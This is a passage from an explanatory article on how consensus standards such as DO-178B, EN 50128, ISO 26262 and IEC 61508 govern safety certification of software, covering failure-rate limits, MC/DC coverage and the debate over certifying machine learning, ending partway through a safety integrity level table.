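# Consensus Safety Standards for Software and the Certification of Machine Learning

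## How software in aircraft, trains and cars is approved

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an assessor it accepts, that a product meets the applicable safety requirements. An authority certifies an aircraft or a train as a whole, and the maker must show that the software on board is fit for its job. For decades engineers have done this mainly by following consensus standards, which are technical documents that the interested parties agree on under rules for handling objections. The best known are DO-178C for airborne software, EN 50128 for railway software and ISO 26262 for the electronics of road vehicles.

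Those standards were developed for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the program's behaviour from examples, so much of what the older standards require has no obvious counterpart. Engineers and regulators have been working on new rules for such software since about 2019. There is disagreement about who should write them, which is hard to follow without knowing how ordinary software is approved.

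### One cockpit instrument, from statute to software

Law, regulation, standard, means of compliance and certification are easy to confuse, but one instrument, the attitude display, is enough to show how they differ. It shows pilots how far the aircraft's nose points up or down (pitch) and how far its wings tilt (roll). Pilots depend on it in cloud, where they can't see the horizon.

Congress requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under section 44704 of title 49 of the US Code, to issue a type certificate for a design when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations. Other certificates cover the production of copies and the condition of each finished aircraft.

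A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under such a law. Section 25.1303 of the FAA's rules for transport aircraft, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a gyroscopically stabilised bank and pitch indicator at each pilot station. Section 25.1309 covers failures in nearly all equipment on board. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) summarises it as requiring that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure.

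Neither rule contains instructions for programmers. Regulators fill this gap with means of compliance, which are methods they have said they will accept for showing that a legal requirement is met. The FAA publishes many of them in advisory circulars. It presents the contents of one, *System Design and Analysis*, as "acceptable means, but not the only means", without the force of law. Another FAA circular, *AC 25-11B* (2014), covers cockpit displays and gives worked examples for attitude. Misleading attitude on both primary displays counts as catastrophic. Losing all the primary displays while the standby instrument still works ranks lower, as major or hazardous. A false horizon is rated worse than a blank screen, presumably because pilots may believe it.

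The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance for the software aspects of certification. DO-178C is a standard and binds nobody on its own. It carries weight because the FAA recognises it and requires applicants who choose to use the circular to follow it in all applicable respects. This includes satisfying every objective that DO-178C sets for the software in question. An objective is something the developer must show to be true of the development, by a method the developer chooses.

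Applicants can also use an alternative to the standard. The FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) described how they could propose to replace all or part of DO-178B, then the current edition. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), similarly allows an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the particular product. The applicant must therefore prove equivalence, which is a strong reason to stay with the standard.

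Certification closes the chain. The regulator examines the evidence, makes its finding and issues the certificate.

The layers of European rules do not correspond exactly to the American ones. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19117*, the European Commission adopts implementing rules that are binding in their entirety, while EASA adopts certification specifications, which it describes as non-binding technical standards. EASA nevertheless uses these specifications to establish what a given applicant must meet. A requirement found in a binding regulation in the United States may therefore appear in a formally non-binding specification in Europe, with much the same effect on the manufacturer.

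### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour of the work

The FAA sets a numerical limit for "extremely improbable". It sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effects and sets an allowable average probability per flight hour for all but the mildest. Engineers calculate a condition's average probability by dividing the number of times they expect it to occur, over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The table combines the FAA's classes with its attitude examples and aviation's assurance levels.

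| Class | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour | Attitude display example | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | Misleading attitude on both primary displays | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ | Misleading attitude on one primary display | B |
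| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ | Misleading attitude on the standby display | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | – | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | – | E |

If all the aircraft of a type fly a total of 100 million hours before the last one retires, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour can be expected 0.1 times. For the FAA, a design that meets such figures provides some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient" evidence, and engineering judgment is also needed.

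Figures of this kind suit parts that wear out. Engineers can measure a pump's failure rate, and a second pump guards against the loss of the first. A programming error, however, is present from the first day and appears whenever certain inputs trigger it. If both primary displays run the same program, both contain the error, so the second display does not protect against it.

Engineers traditionally caught design errors by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA concedes that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The accepted substitute is development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction,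 the more rigorous this work has to be.

An assurance level grades the rigour of the development process. Aviation has development assurance levels (DAL) from A, the strictest, to E. Railways and general industry use safety integrity levels (SIL), of which 4 is the strictest, and the car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), of which D is the strictest. In each industry, the software level prescribes how people must work and is not a measured failure rate. A level A display program has been through the most demanding process, but nobody has observed it running for a billion hours, which would take one copy about 114,000 years.

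### Agreement that is neither unanimity nor a majority vote

Because approval relies so heavily on standards, it matters how people agree on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in their joint Guide 2, define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important section of the interests involved. The process must also seek to take into account the views of all parties concerned and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces this definition and includes a note that consensus need not be unanimous.

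The qualifiers in Guide 2's definition of consensus determine which objections can block a draft. Suppose that 80 of 100 committee members favour a draft and the 20 opponents include every airline on the committee, all objecting to the same test method. The draft would pass a majority vote, but it lacks consensus under Guide 2 because an important part of the concerned interests keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. If instead 99 members agree and one engineer holds out after the committee has heard and answered the objection, the draft can still have consensus without unanimity.

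The United States has a more procedural definition. In its Circular A-119, OMB (2016), the White House budget office, lists five attributes of a body that makes voluntary consensus standards:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part without discrimination and can see how the process works
- balance, with a broad range of parties involved and no single interest dominating the decisions
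- due process, including notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts
- an impartial appeals process for complaints about procedure
- consensus itself, defined as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

Guide 2 gives a determined and important interest group something close to a veto, while OMB guarantees it only a fair hearing. ISO and IEC take the stricter view in their own working rules, under which consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections".

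The voting rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, illustrate how consensus standards are approved. ANSI's *Consensus Vote* requires members who vote no to give reasons and, if possible, wording that would resolve the objection. Under LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, the procedure for US laser safety standards, the drafting subcommittee must address every comment and send unresolved objections to all voting members, who may then change their votes. Anyone still dissatisfied can appeal, but only on procedural grounds. ANSI approves the process used to develop a standard, not its technical content.

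Consensus is therefore evidence that a broad group could accept a document. Whether the document is technically right depends on who was in the group and what they knew, which is a concern for a technique as young as machine learning.

### The bodies on either side

Most aviation standards in this field come from three organisations. RTCA, a US non-profit founded in 1935, publishes DO-178, and volunteers from its member organisations draft its documents. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, issues an equivalent text under its own number, so DO-178C is also ED-12C. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes guidelines on developing whole aircraft systems and assessing their safety. The main European body for railways is CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, which publishes EN 50128. The IEC writes international standards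 for electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields, including road vehicles.

The FAA and EASA certify aircraft designs. National safety authorities and, in the European Union, the EU Agency for Railways authorise trains, drawing on reports from independent assessors. In Europe, a type-approval authority must approve a car model before the maker can sell it. In the United States, no authority approves a model before sale. The manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks and orders recalls afterwards. Writers who cover all three industries tend to broaden the term "certification" to fit these differences. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses it in a sense that need not involve an external authority.

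OMB encourages federal agencies to send staff to standards committees, where they vote as equals with the other members. It also directs agencies to use consensus standards instead of their own, unless that would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical, and to report their reasons when they don't. American policy thus favors standards written by industry committees, though an agency may still reject one it finds inadequate.

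### What machine learning is

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from data. One example, from a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, is a camera system that detects other air traffic. Its training data may consist of images in which people have labelled each object as an aeroplane, a bird or a drone. Learning from labelled examples like these is called supervised learning.

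Delseny and colleagues write the training data as pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as an image, and uᵢ is the correct answer. The training procedure looks for a function h_θ that comes as close as possible to the true relation between inputs and answers. It does this by adjusting numbers called parameters, written θ, to reduce a "loss", a measure of how wrong the function's answers are on the training data. In a neural network, h_θ consists of many connected units, usually in layers. Each unit computes a weighted combination of the numbers it receives and passes the result on. The weights are among the parameters, and a network that handles images can have millions of them.

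The function produced by training can be wrong in several ways. Approximation error occurs when no function of the chosen type comes close to the true relation. Optimisation error occurs when the search settles on parameters that are worse than the best available. Estimation or generalisation error occurs because the training data are only a sample of what the system will meet, so the function that fits them best may not work best in use. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the activities that give confidence in the training data and in a model's behaviour on new data.

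A frozen model does not change once it is in service. On suitable hardware, it can return the same output every time it receives the same input, as conventional software does. Aviation's first certification efforts deal only with frozen models. Delseny and colleagues likewise considered only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, as "a reasonable first step towards certification".

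Engineers also have to state the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as weather, light, speed and place. These conditions are called the operational design domain. For the traffic camera, they might be daylight and clear air below a certain altitude. Without a stated domain, nobody could judge whether the training images represent what the camera will see.

### From within or from outside

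Delseny and colleagues, a Toulouse working group with members from the aircraft, rail and car industries, argued that new certification practices for machine learning must be "endogenous", meaning that they must develop within the field and have the support of its own engineers and scientists. The alternative is for a legislature, regulator or other outside party to impose them.

For the attitude display, Congress and the FAA imposed the goal, and an industry committee that included regulators wrote the method. The dispute over machine learning is also mostly about method, specifically who decides what counts as evidence that a trained model is safe enough. People who build models know best what they can measure, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet. A regulator has less of that interest but may lack expertise and so ask for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

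Much also depends on what "within" means. It could mean machine learning researchers, who invented the techniques but mostly have never taken a product through certification. It could mean the engineers who put the techniques into safety-critical products, such as the staff of Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF who helped to write the Toulouse paper. Or it could mean the whole industry, including its suppliers and standards committees. A standard that aerospace companies draft among themselves comes from within if the word means the industry, but a university researcher who had no part in it may see it as imposed from outside.

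## 1982 to 1992: aviation writes DO-178

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, cockpits moved from analogue gauges and mechanical linkages to digital systems, according to *The Evolution of DO 178 and ED-12 Standards* (2026) by the test-tool vendor Rapita Systems. An old attitude indicator was a gyroscope behind a painted horizon, and engineers could learn how it failed by running it until it wore out. In a digital display, a program draws the horizon. Regulators had rules that required equipment to be safe, and they had figures for how often parts could fail, but they had no accepted way to judge a program.

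The aviation industry and its regulators wrote DO-178, which went through three editions in about ten years. The third, DO-178B, set out the method that developers of airborne software still largely follow.

### Three editions

In the United States, RTCA formed Special Committee 145 in May 1980 to work on software. By October, EUROCAE's Working Group 12 in Europe had a set of software recommendations, ED-35, ready to publish. EUROCAE held it back and worked with RTCA on a common text. This history comes from an appendix to RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), known as DO-178B. RTCA published the first DO-178 in January 1982, and EUROCAE issued its counterpart, ED-12, shortly afterwards. Had the two organizations not worked together, manufacturers who sold on both continents might have faced two different documents from the start.

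*Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), a set of slides by Mike Elliott of Boeing, describes the first edition as a collection of best practices. That edition sorted systems into critical, essential and non-essential. Applicants were asked to meet its intent, but it set no specific objectives, did not cover the software development process, and left unclear which documents the authorities needed to see. It did connect software checking to the FAA's regulations, which gave applicants and officials a shared basis for discussion. People in the industry agreed that it needed revision, and RTCA set up a new committee early in 1983, about a year after publication.

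DO-178A followed in 1985 with much stricter requirements for the development process and its documentation. According to Elliott, many companies were building avionics with software for the first time and didn't know how to satisfy the document. Entire projects failed because applicants and authorities disagreed about what it required, and authorities in different regions applied it differently. Elliott names no failed project and was writing more than twenty years later, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge. But RTCA confirms the cause in its own history, where it gives "differing interpretations" in crucial areas as one reason for a third edition, along with advances in software technology that the previous committee had not foreseen.

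This time the regulator moved first, with the FAA formally asking RTCA for a revision in early 1989. A small group with members from the FAA, the pilots' union, two operators' associations and ARINC, an aviation communications company, reviewed the experience with DO-178A and agreed that it needed revising. RTCA created Special Committee 167 that autumn and told it to make the criteria support "objective compliance demonstration", meaning that two officials looking at the same evidence should reach the same answer.

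DO-178B, which RTCA approved on 1 December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It replaced the three categories with five software levels, A to E. It stated objectives for each process, with tables showing which applied at each level. It put more weight on tests derived from requirements, and it let developers choose the order of the work as long as they defined it in advance.

The membership list in RTCA's document has about 270 names. Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired the American committee, with Michael DeWalt of the FAA as secretary. Daniel Hawkes of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a regulator, chaired the European committee, with Jean-Michel Nogué of the manufacturer Aerospatiale as secretary. The FAA had about 25 people on the list, and Boeing and Honeywell had nearly 20 each. Most of the others worked for makers of aircraft, engines and avionics.

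Six members came from universities, including Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Bev Littlewood, who studied the statistics of software failure. George Finelli of NASA helped lead the working group on verification. Only one member worked for an airline, British Airways, and only one for the pilots' union, although the airlines also had people from their trade association and from ARINC. No passenger group appears on the list.

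### How a voluntary document became the normal route

The committee stated that its guidelines are "not mandated by law, but represent a consensus of the aviation community", so it avoided the words "shall" and "must". The FAA gave the document its practical force through Advisory Circular 20-115.

The FAA issued the first version of this circular in 1982, when DO-178 appeared, and new versions in 1986 and 1993 for DO-178A and DO-178B. These early circulars were brief and did little more than name the current edition as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of software approval. This made DO-178 the normal route, since applicants who chose an alternative had to prove it was equivalent. According to RTCA, by 1989 manufacturers and certification authorities around the world were using DO-178A or its European equivalent as their primary source of guidance.

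Acceptance under DO-178B was never automatic, because the applicant deals with the regulator from the beginning. The applicant first writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which describes the system, the proposed software levels and how the team will meet the objectives. The regulator reviews the plan and must agree to any unusual method in it. If a company has misread an objective, it can find out from this review before writing the code, provided the official reads the objective correctly. At the end, the applicant submits a summary of what the team did and where it departed from the plan.

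Officials did not always agree. In November 1990, a year into the work on DO-178B, representatives of certification authorities began meeting as the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) to give the drafters consistent advice. The group eventually included members from the Americas, Europe and Asia.

Industry and regulators wrote DO-178B together, but regulators did much of the work of settling what it meant after publication. Many projects turned out not to comply with the standard, and authorities varied widely in how they checked. CAST worked out a common approach to assessment, which the FAA developed into four audits covering planning, development, verification and the final results. From 1998, CAST also issued position papers on disputed points. These papers were not official policy, but applicants could learn from them how regulators were likely to read the text.

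### Why DO-178 governs the work and not the failure rate

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is on the order of one in a billion flight hours. Both the 1985 and the 1992 committees looked for a way to apply that limit to software such as the attitude display's. They examined methods for estimating the probability that errors remain after verification, and RTCA reports the conclusion that the methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed to the level required". DO-178B therefore contains no numerical error rates for software.

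A short calculation shows how large the difficulty is. Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

After n failure-free hours, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

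After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails less than about three times per 1,000 hours. Lowering that bound to one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years. A fleet that flew 100 million hours over its operating life without a software failure would support a bound of only 3 failures in 100 million hours, which is 30 times too high, and the evidence would come too late for certification.

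The calculation also assumes, generously, that the tests resemble real flights and that somebody recognises every wrong output. If the program fails once and the programmers correct it, the corrected program is a new one, so its failure-free testing has to start again from zero.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and then tried to find a way around it. Their standard example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

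One possible shortcut is to project forward how quickly a program improves as programmers remove errors. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier NASA-sponsored experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 after programmers removed six errors. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target. But each remaining error is rarer than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

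Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, two of them should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But in a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers seem to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Another set of versions might fail together less often, but confirming that its joint failures were rare enough would take the same impossible amount of testing.

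Littlewood, who had sat on the DO-178B committee, reached a similar result with Lorenzo Strigini by a different kind of statistics. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

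t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires either a billion failure-free hours of testing or strong reasons to trust the program before testing begins.

Their argument is awkward for DO-178 because it casts doubt on whether a good development process can supply those reasons. They asked how much a process's past successes should increase trust in it. If the process has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n projects so far, and the observer had no earlier opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, leaving a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. That is far from the confidence that a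 limit of one in a billion implies. The successes are also hard to count, since nobody can measure whether an earlier product met the target.

The testing limit explains why the committees turned to the development process, but it doesn't show that the process delivers the required safety. Littlewood and Strigini called the approach in DO-178A "some other, insufficient method of certification". They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers set them for everything else. Where the evidence couldn't support the required number, they suggested designing the larger system to depend less on software. British guidelines for nuclear power took this approach at the time, and never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands.

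Defenders of DO-178B drew the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that they had begun citing arguments like its own in the standard's favour, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate the number, it is right to certify without one. This is a sound defence of certifying without a number, but it leaves open how much safety the prescribed work brings, a question that researchers took up after 1992.

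RTCA's DO-178B warns safety engineers that they cannot use software levels in their calculations the way they use hardware failure rates. For example, an engineer calculating the probability that an attitude display will mislead the pilots can enter failure rates for the sensor and the screen, but the program has only a software level, which is a letter.

### What the developer has to show

The safety assessment of the aircraft system determines the software's level. If software errors could contribute to several failure conditions, the most severe condition sets the level. Software for the primary attitude displays is Level A.

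The design of the system can change the level a program needs. If an independent monitor compares the displayed attitude with another source and blanks the screen when the two disagree, an error in the display program leads to a blank screen, which the FAA rates as less severe than a false horizon. Under DO-178B, the display program may then drop to the level that matches the loss of the display. The monitor takes on the higher level because the pilots now depend on it, and the designers have to show that no single fault can both disable the monitor and corrupt the display. A monitor is usually much simpler than the function it checks, so the most demanding work applies to a smaller program.

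The level determines how many objectives apply, and how many of these the developer must satisfy "with independence".

| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 | Statement coverage |
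| D | Minor | 28 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that somebody other than the author of an item checks it, although a suitable tool can sometimes take that person's place. Level A adds only one objective to level B, the strictest form of structural coverage. The larger difference is that level A requires independence for 11 more objectives.

#### From requirement to code and back

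The objectives follow a chain that starts with the aircraft system's needs. Developers turn these needs into high-level requirements, which define what the software must do. They then refine those into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information.

For the attitude display, a high-level requirement might be to warn the pilots when the two attitude sources differ by more than five degrees for one second. The low-level requirements could be to compare the sources 20 times a second, add one to a counter after each disagreement, reset it to zero after each agreement, and display a warning when it reaches 20. A programmer can turn this directly into code. A tester can feed in 19 disagreements and check that no warning appears, then add a twentieth and check that it does.

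Traceability is the set of documented links along this chain. A reviewer can follow the links downwards to check that the team has implemented and tested every requirement, or upwards, from code to requirements, to find code that no requirement calls for. Such code may be dangerous, for example if a programmer has added a shortcut that ignores the second source during start-up.

Some requirements arise from design choices and do not trace to a higher-level requirement. DO-178B calls these derived requirements. One example is the requirement to reset the counter after a single agreement, which means the warning never appears if the sources disagree for most of every second but agree for an instant. Developers must identify derived requirements and explain why they exist, so that the people responsible for the safety of the whole system can judge the consequences.

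Verification runs alongside this work. RTCA states that "testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors", so the objectives combine tests with reviews and analyses. Reviewers check that the requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable. They check the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Testers then use both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as corrupted data or values outside the permitted range.

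DO-178B also applies to tools. If a tool writes code that nobody will check afterwards, its makers normally have to develop it to the same level as the software it produces. The standard allows this kind of approval only for deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

Every document, review, analysis and test needs a record showing that somebody has examined it for accuracy and completeness. Teams usually keep these records as completed checklists, archived with the certification file. Leslie Johnson, a practitioner at Boeing, singled out this evidence and the rigorous verification as the parts that companies found difficult.

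#### Measuring what the tests have missed

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. A gap can mean that a test is missing or that the requirements omit something the code does. It can also reveal dead code, which serves no purpose and was left in the program by a design error. Developers should remove it. If code is inactive on purpose, for example because it serves another model of aircraft, developers have to show that it can't run by accident.

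The coverage requirements become stricter from level C to level A. Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests run every statement in the program at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition, a single true-or-false element of a decision, can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

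Take a cockpit warning that sounds if "(A and B) or C" is true, where

- A means that the aircraft is below 500 feet
- B means that the landing gear is up
- C means that a pilot is pressing the test button

Three conditions have eight possible combinations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 110 means low, gear up and button not pressed. Four of the eight are enough for MC/DC.

| Test (A, B, C) | Situation | Warning |
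|---|---|---|
| 110 | Low, gear up | Yes |
| 010 | High, gear up | No |
| 100 | Low, gear down | No |
| 101 | Low, gear down, button pressed | Yes |

Tests 110 and 010 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 110 and 100 show the same for B, and tests 100 and 101 for C. In general, MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests for a decision with N separate conditions, while testing every combination takes 2^N. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

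The weaker measures would let more errors through. Decision coverage needs only one test with a warning and one without, so tests 110 and 010 would be enough. Suppose the programmer had swapped the operators and written "A or (B and C)". This program would pass both tests but fail test 100, because it sounds the warning whenever the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its gear down, as it does on every normal landing.

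MC/DC does not catch everything either. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "A and (B or C)", all four tests would still give the expected results and would count as full MC/DC of the faulty code. The two versions differ only when A is false and C is true, so a pilot who pressed the test button at cruising altitude would hear nothing. A reviewer who compared the code with the requirement would have a good chance of seeing the error, as would a tester who thought to try the button at altitude. This is why DO-178B includes overlapping checks, and why 100% coverage is weak evidence that a program is correct.

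MC/DC also depends on the program's decisions appearing in the code, where an engineer can list them. Neural networks fit this requirement poorly, as researchers later pointed out in detail.

### The logic of writing rules by consensus

An FAA official writing a software rule alone in 1980 would probably have started from the limit of one in a billion, which applied to everything else, and demanded proof that nobody could give. The committees included people who had tried to produce such evidence, and they removed the demand. The strongest argument for letting people help write the rules they must follow is that they know which parts are feasible.

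A company can also call something infeasible when it is only expensive. Rivalry between members partly guards against this kind of self-interest. Boeing served on the DO-178B committee with Aerospatiale, British Aerospace and Deutsche Airbus, its competitors in the Airbus partnership, and Honeywell served with Rockwell Collins. If one company had proposed an objective that its own tools happened to satisfy, its competitors would have had the knowledge to notice and a motive to object. Rivals can still agree on something that suits all of them, such as cheaper rules, but that does not seem to fully explain the finished document, because the members accepted MC/DC and 25 independent checks at level A, both of which cost them money.

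The regulators' presence was a further safeguard, and it also benefited the FAA. FAA staff spent three years in working groups with engineers who built flight software every day, so when they later audited projects, they knew the reasons behind the objectives as well as the text. An agency would find that knowledge hard to buy, and the FAA would not have gained it by writing a rule alone.

DO-178 is a poor example of an industry regulating itself, because the FAA asked for the 1992 revision, a British regulator chaired the European side, and the authorities kept the power to reject the result. But most of the drafters were engineers from the companies that would have to use it, so outsiders did not impose it either. Academic software researchers had a small part in the work, and at least one such researcher, Littlewood, publicly criticised the approach a year after the document appeared.

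One drawback of consensus is that it takes time, and each edition of DO-178 took longer than the last. The RTCA committee finished the first in about 20 months. DO-178A took roughly two years, and DO-178B more than three. Work on DO-178C began in 2005 and was still unfinished when Elliott gave his talk in 2011. He remarked that "consensus" changes the longer the effort lasts, perhaps because the people taking part change too.

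His own subject, object-oriented programming, shows how this can affect a new technique. It organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on that data, and it was common in other industries by the 1990s. Aviation specialists began a handbook on it in 2000 and stopped work in 2005. A subgroup of the DO-178C committee then took over the material. Elliott calls the group a "problem child" that made little progress for two years, until new people arrived and abandoned the handbook as a starting point. The committee voted to accept a supplement in October 2009, but some members were still attacking it a year later. Object-oriented programming is a way of writing ordinary code, so it departs much less from established practice than machine learning does.

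When members can't settle a point, they can also agree on a vague phrase and leave somebody else to resolve it later. DO-178B requires the degree of structural coverage "appropriate to the software level" and specifies that degree in its tables, but it left other terms open. In 2001 CAST was still explaining which variants of MC/DC, the strictest test in the standard, the authorities would accept. In 2002, nearly ten years after the standard was published, CAST issued a paper on what counts as a "decision", a definition that MC/DC depends on.

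Elliott also objected to the wording, arguing that some of the objectives are really methods, and gave MC/DC as an example. If the objective is to achieve MC/DC, no other method can satisfy it, however good that method is at finding errors.

RTCA owns the copyright in DO-178B and sells the document, so the public has to pay to read the text that regulators use to judge aircraft software. Joining the committee costs far more than buying a copy, because members are volunteers and in practice their employers pay their salaries and travel. The DO-178C committee met in cities including London, Vienna, Paris, Marseille and Long Beach. Boeing could send nearly 20 people to the DO-178B committee, while Narco Avionics, which made radios for light aircraft, had one member. Small companies could take part, but one person cannot follow five working groups at once, and a company that can't spare anyone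 learns the rules after others have agreed on them.

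## 1985 to 2018: rail and automotive standards

Computers took over safety functions on the ground in the same years as in the cockpit. Refineries had relied on relays and mechanical devices to keep storage tanks from overflowing, and in the 1980s engineers began to use small computers for such tasks. More than one industry had to make these computers safe, and most plants had no equivalent of the FAA to approve each design before use. Regulators and engineers wrote a general standard, IEC 61508, and the railway and car industries adapted it to their own products.

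### From a British booklet to IEC 61508

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issued a booklet called "Microprocessors in Industry" in 1981 and guidelines on programmable electronic systems (computer-based controls) in 1987. Brazendale (1995), writing from inside HSE, reports in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that feedback on the guidelines showed demand for a standard that any industry could use. The IEC had set up a task group in 1985 to consider such a standard, and two IEC working groups, one for software and one for whole systems, drafted it. Ron Bell of HSE chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, so again a regulator's employee helped to lead the work.

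Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2004) gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before it overheats. Heat-resistant insulation might protect against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to an input.

Early experience with computer control was poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which describes the 1993 IEC draft, lists badly planned projects, inadequate safety requirements, and documents that nobody had properly checked against what was in the plant. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that in 60% of them the cause was present before the system went into use. Brazendale traces most of the failures to inadequate specifications but warns that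 the sample is too small for general conclusions.

Testing a finished system won't reveal errors in its specification, because testers check the system against that specification. Accident investigators therefore arrived at the same remedy as the DO-178 committees, which was to control how people do the work. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the lack of an accepted way to quantify software failure also contributed to this choice.

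Besides HSE's guidance, *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (Easton, 2024) lists guidance from a British equipment users' association in 1989, American chemical engineers in 1992 and the Instrument Society of America in 1995. It describes IEC 61508 as the culmination of more than two decades of such work. In Germany, according to Brazendale, the TÜV inspection companies were already certifying safety controllers against a draft national standard, so buyers evidently wanted certificates before experts had agreed on what certification should mean.

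The IEC published the seven parts of IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000 and revised them in 2010. Companies can apply the standard directly where their industry has no standard of its own, and IEC committees must draw on it, where applicable, when they write standards for a particular industry. Bell (2005), in *Introduction to IEC 61508*, described it as an emerging key standard in many industrial sectors, and distinguished these from aerospace and military work. Aviation continued to use its existing standard, DO-178B.

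### Safety integrity levels and graded techniques

Under IEC 61508, engineers derive safety requirements from hazards. The IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift for cleaning. Engineers first specify that if someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. They then determine how reliable this response has to be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or cut it off and how often people lift the cover. In this example, the response must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

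Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. The standard uses one scale for protection that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work frequently or all the time.

| SIL | Rarely needed: probability of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
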